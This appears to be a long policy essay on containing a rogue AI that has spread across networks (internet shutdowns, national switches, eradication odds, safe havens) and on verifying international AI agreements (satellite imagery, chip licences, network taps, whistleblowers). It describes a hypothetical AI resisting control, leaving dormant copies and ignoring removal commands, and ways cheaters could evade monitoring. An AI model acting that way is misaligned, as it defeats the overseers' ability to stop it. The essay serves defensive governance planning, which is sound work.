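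The shift may be slow. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the withdrawal was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the French company Thales signed a cloud partnership with Google in May, although that was before the withdrawal. Separate clouds also help in an emergency, because a government that controls its own cloud can shut down a rogue system there even if the US government does not respond.

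Other governments may also know too little about American models to help stop them. The US government now reviews leading models before release under a framework it has not published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, a foreign government might have to contain a system its own experts have never tested.

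### Cutting the global network

If copies of an AI system are running where no provider can stop them, governments could try to cut the connections between them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own and at short notice. Vermeer considers this only for a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat.

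One option is routing. A few very large companies, known as Tier 1 networks, carry traffic across the internet's backbone. If all of them withdrew their routes at the same moment, most of the internet would become unreachable. For this to stop a rogue AI, Vermeer says three things would have to be true:

- The US government could gain control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once.
- It could then halt their routing quickly.
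- The AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller or private networks.

The first would be very hard, because there is no official list of these companies and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. Vermeer considers the last assumption especially doubtful for a highly capable AI.

The United States is better placed to attack the domain name system. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers, which form its top level, on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 13 root servers went down, name lookups would continue for a while from stored answers, but most would probably fail after about a day.

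However, people need domain names much more than software does, since an AI could use numerical addresses or a saved copy of the directory. Russia has its own copies of the root servers, so Russian networks might be disrupted less than American ones. Shutting down the root servers could therefore hurt ordinary users in allied countries most, while a rogue AI kept communicating.

Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still work, so partial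 disconnection would slow an AI's copying and coordination but not stop them.

These measures would not remove any copies of the AI, and Vermeer concludes that they would "contain, but not eradicate" it. To eradicate it, governments would also have to remove every running and stored copy, without using the internet to organise the work. Response teams would lose their shared databases, their usual way of sending patches, and most of their contact with foreign colleagues. Vermeer therefore recommends that governments plan and coordinate beforehand, so that they can act locally and nationally in a crisis.

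Cutting network connections can sometimes end an incident by itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. If ordinary trading agents in several countries drive one another into a harmful spiral, separating them may be enough. But an AI that deliberately resists control could leave dormant copies on many devices, and restoring the connections before removing those copies would let the incident resume.

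### Whether national switches help

Vermeer leaves out local options, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, where a sovereign internet might help. Vermeer judges physical disconnection infeasible unless countries first rebuild their networks to allow it, and a few countries have already done much of this rebuilding. Iran has repeatedly cut itself off from the global internet, Russia has rehearsed doing so, and China blocked most encrypted web traffic at its border for 74 minutes in 2025.

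The measured cases give some idea of what such a switch can do. The figures do not all measure the same thing, and they come mainly from companies and groups that monitor internet traffic.

| Cut-off | Time to take effect | Loss of connectivity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 20 minutes | About 90% of routes | 5 days |
| Iran, November 2019 | About a day | About 95% | About a week |
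| Iran, June 2025 | About a day, in stages | About 97% | Several days |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 7 hours | Nearly 99% | About three weeks before service began to return |

Egypt's internet shutdown was the fastest. Its providers, one after another, withdrew about 3,500 routes, although a provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for several more days. In 2025 and 2026 Iran relied more on filtering. Many of its addresses stayed visible in the global routing table while equipment inside the country blocked nearly all traffic to and from them. This let officials keep chosen connections open, including for government users.

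Those exceptions made up a small share of traffic, but they matter because a rogue AI on an approved Iranian server might keep its foreign connection while almost everyone else lost theirs. Smugglers had also brought in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service. The authorities jammed some of the terminals, but people still used Starlink to send messages and videos abroad.

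The time a cut takes is also a problem. In the seven hours before the cut took full effect, a worm as fast as Code Red could grow from one copy to hundreds or even thousands. Iran also chose when to act, but a government responding to a foreign warning would first have to decide whether to believe it.

Shutting off a country's internet is expensive, though the exact cost is uncertain. The OECD estimated that Egypt lost at least $90 million in a five-day shutdown. The monitoring group NetBlocks put the cost of Iran's January 2026 shutdown at about $37 million a day. At that rate, the 88-day blackout that began later that winter would have cost about $3.3 billion. These estimates rest on rough economic models, but the 88-day blackout shows that a determined government can keep a shutdown going for months. Iran did this by relying on its domestic network, which an AI already inside the country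 could also have used. A country whose shops and hospitals depend on foreign cloud services would probably have to reconnect much sooner.

Switches are also missing in some of the places where they could matter most. According to the research group Epoch AI, cited by Nolan, the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. China has a central filter at its border, but the United States has no comparable switch. If a rogue system were running in Virginia, other countries could cut their connections to American networks, but the US government would have to rely on orders to cloud companies and internet providers. Within the United States, those orders might work better than a switch because they could stop the machines running the system.

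### When a block keeps an attack running

Blocking network access can make an attack worse if the malicious program depends on the network to stop. WannaCry, a worm that began spreading on 12 May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. If a site at that address replied, the copy stopped. Otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files, demanded payment and looked for more computers to infect.

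Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned a web address that the WannaCry worm tried to contact, and he registered it about seven hours after the outbreak began. He wanted to track the worm and did not know that registering the address would stop it. New copies that could reach the site then shut themselves down.

Security teams normally block any address that malicious software contacts, but blocking this one kept the worm from receiving the reply that would have stopped it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to tell organisations not to block it. Cutting a country off from the global internet would have had the same effect on every infected computer there, unless officials had exempted the site or run a copy of it inside the country.

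A developer might build a remote stop command into an AI system, but an emergency network cut-off would prevent the command from arriving. Other designs would stop a system that stays disconnected, including chips that shut down when their licence expires and cannot be renewed online. Before cutting off a system, officials therefore need to know how it behaves without a connection, and the developer is most likely to know.

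Even when software can be removed remotely, doing so across borders may depend on authorities in each country. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned address that controlled a version of PlugX, a spying program linked to Chinese hackers. Within six months, infected machines in more than 170 countries had contacted the address. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could in principle have removed it from all of them. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because sending the command meant changing other people's computers. A US court allowed the FBI to remove PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

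Sekoia's command to remove the PlugX malware could not reach a machine behind a filter that blocked Sekoia's address. It also could not clean infected USB sticks that were not plugged in, and these might reinfect a computer later. PlugX did not resist removal, but a rogue AI might ignore such a command or change the code that carries it out.

### Why eradication needs everyone

A country that cuts its foreign network links and removes every copy of the AI system inside its borders is safe as long as the links stay cut, even if other countries fail to remove their copies. Eradicating the system worldwide is much harder, because one surviving copy can spread again after the networks reconnect.

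Suppose ten states have copies of a rogue AI, and each has a 90% chance of removing all of its own. On average nine succeed. But if their chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

| Chance that each state succeeds | All of 3 states | All of 10 states | All of 30 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

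The 90% figure is invented, and the states' chances would not be independent. If one team found a reliable way to detect the AI and shared it, every state's chance would rise. If the AI had an unknown hiding place, they might all fail. A single reluctant state matters more than either possibility. If nine states each have a 90% chance and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that all succeed falls to 19%, and if the tenth refuses to act, it falls to zero.

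Network borders could help with eradication if the first attempt fails. Suppose all ten states try twice, and each attempt again has an independent 90% chance of success. With open networks, a surviving copy could reinfect the countries that had already succeeded, so all ten would have to start again. Their chance of eradicating the AI in one of the two rounds would be about 58%:

1 − (1 − 0.35)^2 ≈ 58%

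If closed borders kept the cleared countries clean, only the countries that failed would need to try again. Each country would then have a 99% chance of succeeding within two rounds, and the chance that all ten succeed would be 0.99^10, or about 90%.

This is probably the best case for national switches, but its conditions are demanding. The borders have to be almost completely closed between attempts, and the countries have to exchange detection methods and results while they are closed. A few offline channels set up in advance, such as satellite phones and couriers, might be enough for this exchange. The two governments with the most AI computing would have to be able to use them with each other, even during other disputes.

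### Safe havens and states that decline to act

A government might leave copies running because it doubts a foreign warning, lacks the experts to find them, or does not want to shut down a cloud that thousands of businesses use. It may also want to keep the model. If the rogue system is a secret American model that has escaped, any country that finds a copy has some of the most valuable software in the world. Its intelligence services would have good reason to keep a copy on a disconnected machine, even if the government shut down every running copy. Other countries could not easily find that stored copy, and someone might steal it or turn it on years later.

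Criminals already benefit from similar havens. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to a ransomware gang. Dutch police were able to take 127 of the company's servers offline because those servers were in Amsterdam. They could not do the same to servers in Russia or arrest the people there who ran the business.

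Russia has sometimes acted against cybercriminals when it suited the government. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of the ransomware group REvil and said the United States had requested the arrests. A few weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and in April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel the two governments used to discuss such cases. Russian officials would fear a rogue AI more than a gang that mostly robbed foreigners, so they might cooperate more readily, but they would first need a working channel.

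Other states could try to isolate a haven from outside, but this is harder than cutting their own foreign links, which they can do without anyone's permission. Isolating a haven that wants to stay connected requires every neighbour and satellite company that links it to the world to take part. If one neighbour keeps its links open, traffic from the haven can pass through that country and appear to come from there.

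Some proposals involve acting inside a haven without its consent. Vermeer discusses a hypothetical "hunter/killer" AI that would spread from machine to machine, find the rogue system and delete it. This is one of the few ideas aimed at eradicating the rogue system, but the hunter might also escape control. It would have to break into computers in other countries, where officials could easily mistake it for the attack it was meant to stop. A country with a sovereign internet would also try to block it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that dealing with a system entrenched around the world will take either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

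Physical attack is the remaining option. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex showed that drones can disable large AI data centres within days, but a state that bombed another's data centres to stop a rogue AI would risk war over a danger the other state might not believe in. Bombing would also miss copies of the AI on ordinary servers, and it could destroy the records investigators needed to find those copies.

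## Verifying AI agreements when networks and clouds are separate

A government that has removed its copies of a rogue AI cannot know whether others have removed theirs unless it can check. Governments also need a way to check whether others are keeping a promise not to train models above a certain size. Checking usually requires some access to the networks, clouds and data centres that states are now closing to one another.

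### What an agreement would need checked

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so each company wants proof that the others are slowing too. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

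Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale AI training. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Inspectors might need to know where the large clusters are (a cluster is a set of AI chips that work together as one machine), whether a training run exceeded a limit, or whether someone really switched a system off. The most detailed study of how to find out is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND. They reduce the problem to four questions:

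1. Did the declared computing really produce the models and outputs that the owner says it did?
2. Do those models meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test?
3. Has the owner also used a declared cluster for something undeclared?
4. Does anyone have a large cluster that they have not declared at all?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

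Agreements would probably set training limits as a number of operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 10,000 of them would perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This cluster would pass that figure in about a month.

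Each method of verification needs a different kind of access:

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Location and rough size of large sites | Small or disguised sites; what the chips compute | None for images; utility records for power data |
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Smuggled chips and many resales | Records of chip makers, distributors and resellers |
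| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips in storage; what they compute | A connection to the chip and a secure key inside it |
| Licences in chips | Which chips have permission to run | Chips without the feature, or with a broken one | Cooperation from chip makers |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Encrypted data and untapped links | Devices inside the data centre, and decryption keys |
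| Power sensors | How hard the machines are working | Small undeclared jobs | Devices inside the data centre |
| Re-running declared workloads | Whether a run gives the claimed result | Runs that nobody declared | Code, data and computers that both sides trust |
| Inspectors | Which chips are present | Unknown sites and staged equipment | Entry to the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and attempts to cheat | Plans known only to a few loyal people | Safe contact with staff |

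### Looking from outside

Satellite images do not depend on the cooperation of the country being photographed, and no national filter can block them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that these images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, so a cluster just under this size could exceed the EU's training compute threshold in about a month without satellites reliably finding it.

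Public information about where AI chips are located has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner isn't enough to tell which building a chip is in. Another 1.12 million are counted in China's total with no named owner. An intelligence agency would do better, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources.

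A state could also hide a data centre underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater sites would be to detect, and considers heat, sound and visible traces as possible signs. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build such a site, so hiring one adds more people who might reveal it.

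Verification gets harder if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden clusters would fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would work for longer. Yet most of the proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites.

Sales records could help verify an agreement because few companies make advanced chips. But Nvidia's chips may pass through a server builder, a distributor and several small resellers before anyone uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that tracing these sales abroad would require foreign companies' records and perhaps inspections. It proposes using document checks mainly to confirm that American companies do not sell directly to prohibited customers. Even then, a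 buyer can forge documents or buy through a shell company.

### What outsiders learned about Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of its computing power, which Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain. The method had five main steps:

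1. The researchers bought satellite images of the three zones of the campus, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they assumed it did not hold powerful AI chips and left it out.
2. For the four finished buildings in the other zones, they worked out from the number, type and size of the cooling units how much heat the buildings could shed. This implied enough capacity for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
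3. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use. Moving fans leave coloured ghosts in some images, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August.
4. They inferred the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip enters service four months after its sale. This gave about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
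5. They converted these into H100s, counting each 910C as 0.76 of one.

The result was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

Other governments could use the estimate to check a declaration. If China declared 10,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, they would have good reason to question the figure. But they could not use the images to dispute a declaration of 60,000, even if the true figure were 100,000.

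The estimate reveals almost nothing about what the chips are doing. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training large models and running them, and the fans turn during both. With the same assumptions as before, 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about 36 days to perform 10^26 operations, or between 21 and 80 days across Epoch's range. The chips at Horinger might have completed such a training run this autumn, or they might have been used the whole time to answer customers' questions.

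The timing is also approximate. A crane still stood over one building in March 2026, and the building was running by 12 May, so outsiders can date its start only to within about ten weeks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* draws on seven high-resolution images. It also relies on a local government filing for another building's completion and on a reported figure for how full the region's server racks are (about 76%), both of which officials could stop publishing.

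Horinger was relatively easy to find because of its size, but it held only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Many of the rest may be in smaller buildings.

### Checks on the chips themselves

Timing a chip's replies is one way to track it after its sale. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is probably no more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as highly effective and not invasive, although it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

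In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The issuer could refuse to renew licences for a cluster that breaks the rules. This would make the licence a means of enforcement as well as a check, and the issuer could abuse it. The licence would also depend on the chip being secure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break into one of Intel's certified security components in 2020. If a similar flaw were found in AI chips, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

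Chips can also help prove what they have computed. Some already support confidential computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown in a pilot that organisations can test private data this way without revealing it to one another. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to keep secrets from the United States or China, because companies did not design it to resist a great power.

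### Checks inside the data centre

Separate devices may be easier to trust than features inside a chip. A network tap copies some of the data passing between machines so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Two governments could jointly design a simple tap and take sample units apart to look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues caution that a tap on every link between chips would require new versions of the surrounding hardware, and that inspectors cannot use encrypted data without the key.

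The owner does not have to give inspectors the data at once. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a large study led from Oxford, describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. As data passes through the network, a device turns it into a short digital fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different one.
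2. The owner later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprints, test it against the rules, and release only the verdict.

The tests can include re-running random parts of a declared training run. If 10% of the parts are false, re-running 29 of them gives about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false part:

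1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%

This works only if inspectors can recognise a false part of the record. A cheat may be able to invent a record that looks right when inspectors re-run it, and researchers are still developing tests to detect such forgeries.

Re-running declared work also cannot reveal undeclared runs. To detect those, Baker and colleagues suggest using power sensors, which show roughly how much computing a cluster did in total, so that inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. But if the readings are accurate only to within 5%, the owner of a 200,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough for the 100-day run calculated earlier.

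Some of this equipment is at the pilot stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture all of a cluster's outside traffic for later checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a trial that combines taps with re-running work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and one rack is far smaller than a national network of data centres. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its system, and the team will publish its results even when the system fails.

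Someone in the building can confirm fairly easily that a cluster is off, but it is much harder to confirm that its owner has deleted a model. Amodo is working on memory wipes. In one kind of check, inspectors fill a machine's entire memory with random data and then ask the machine to return it, which it can do only if it has overwritten whatever was there. This check can't detect a copy on a disk in another building.

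### People as a source of evidence

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records, look for tampering, and check that machines work. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server company Super Micro over a scheme to smuggle servers to China. The prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone, the smugglers prepared for an inspection by filling a site with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that on arrival, inspectors should check the credentials of the company's representatives against those the company submitted beforehand, and test whether the equipment runs.

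Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their tools might carry over. Baker and colleagues recommend one such tool, which is to check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

Staff might report violations that technical monitoring cannot detect. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. However, people's choices are not independent, and a government planning a violation would pick staff it trusted and watch them closely. Automation could also reduce the number of people who need to know about a violation. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude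 was writing most of the code added to the company's own software.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, while the technical methods still need a lot of research. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, detailed rules on AI weapons would be very hard to verify, because few armies would let a rival examine their weapons.

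### How separation narrows the view

When countries build their own clouds, foreign suppliers lose information about their customers there. An American cloud company that rents chips to a Chinese laboratory knows how many it supplies and for how long, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check such records. If the laboratory moves to a Chinese cloud, American auditors have no such records to check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without some rule requiring suppliers to know their customers. Export controls may therefore limit Chinese laboratories while making their work harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

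Domestic chips cause a similar problem. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 AI processors that Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) describes as fully domestically developed. Any licence or location check that Nvidia builds into its chips would be missing from these unless China added one. Huawei has worked on its own version of confidential computing, but American officials would have to trust Huawei's design, as Chinese officials would Nvidia's. They could not settle the matter by taking a chip apart, because a full examination would destroy it, according to Harack and colleagues.

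This is a good reason to put the checks in separate devices. A tap or power sensor does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rivals could build it together in an older factory. Tracking new chips, by contrast, would require access to the Chinese factories that make them and to the companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States that dominate the rest of the supply chain.

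Network filters could also disrupt location checks. If the Great Firewall delayed or blocked messages to a chip in China, a missing reply might mean that someone had moved the chip, or only that the filter had stopped the message. Putting the trusted server inside China would solve this, but the country being checked would then control the server.

Secrecy laws are a further obstacle. China's Data Security Law restricts what organisations can give to foreign courts and police. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five employees. A few months later, a revised counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to more kinds of documents and data. An inspector collecting server logs would need explicit protection from these laws. American law could also obstruct inspections, since showing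 controlled chip technology to a foreign citizen can require an export licence even inside the United States. Both governments could write exemptions into a treaty, but until they did, companies would probably refuse requests for information.

### How isolation could help inspectors

Isolation helps inspectors at the level of a single data centre. If all of a cluster's outside traffic goes through a few cables, inspectors need to tap only those cables, and can also limit how much data passes through them.

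A limit on bandwidth makes it harder to combine several hidden sites in one training run. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters. In the ordinary method, they exchange an update for every parameter after each step. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange would send 16 trillion bits and take about 4.4 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges would take more than 50 years.

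However, newer methods need far less communication. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small models well while exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. If this worked equally well for the trillion-parameter model, the two sites would need 200 exchanges, which would take about 37 days. Harack and colleagues assume in their planning that training across many sites will work with little loss. To make the run impractical again, inspectors would need a limit closer to 10 megabits a second. The exchanges would then take about ten years, although compression could shorten this considerably.

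A limit that strict would allow about 300 chatbot answers a second, at 4 kilobytes each. This might suit a research site but not a company that serves millions of people or produces video. The draft treaty includes bandwidth limits to let chips run existing models while preventing them from training new ones. But sites can also help train a model by generating text for it to learn from, which needs little bandwidth. Couriers could also carry updates on disks if the sites had to exchange them only every few hours.

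A sovereign internet does not provide this kind of isolation. The Great Firewall restricts traffic between China and other countries, but two hidden sites in China could exchange updates over domestic links without crossing it. Russia's TSPU equipment could in principle monitor traffic between Russian cities, but it is controlled by the Russian state, which other countries would want to check. Network limits help verification only if they surround each cluster and inspectors can confirm them.

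Large national clouds could make inspection easier if they gathered a country's chips into a few known buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten value this concentration because officials can cut power to a whole site from one point if other checks fail. But if thirty countries each build a national cloud, inspectors will need access to all thirty, and many of the new sites may be too small for satellites to identify.

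### Whether states would let inspectors in

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah, and neither side needed to see everything inside. Putting taps around a data centre is a similar arrangement, though a model on a disk is much easier to carry out unnoticed than a missile.

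AI companies and governments have secrets to protect. A developer's models and methods are worth stealing, and the data centre it uses might also serve an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and they propose the fingerprints and the neutral data centre to address it. I would be surprised if either government trusted such a system with military secrets soon, since its builders could have left a backdoor.

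Smaller countries have a different worry, because a chip that needs a foreign licence is close to the "kill switch" that many of them already fear. The workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in return for safety commitments. Inspection could be one of those commitments. But many governments do not regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and those with little to offer it might doubt that the guarantee would last.

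That bargain would not work with China, because it has its own chips and models. Beijing and Washington would probably accept inspectors only if each feared the other's unchecked AI more than being inspected. Their 2026 agreements covered talks and a channel for incidents, and neither side has publicly offered to let the other inspect a data centre.

Governments can prepare for verification before a treaty exists. Avellar and Grunewald note that export controls offer a chance to test location checks and audits that a later agreement could use. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could one day enter the centres without seeing that equipment. A country planning a sovereign cloud can do this fairly cheaply at the design stage, but moving military work out of a finished data centre would be slow and expensive.
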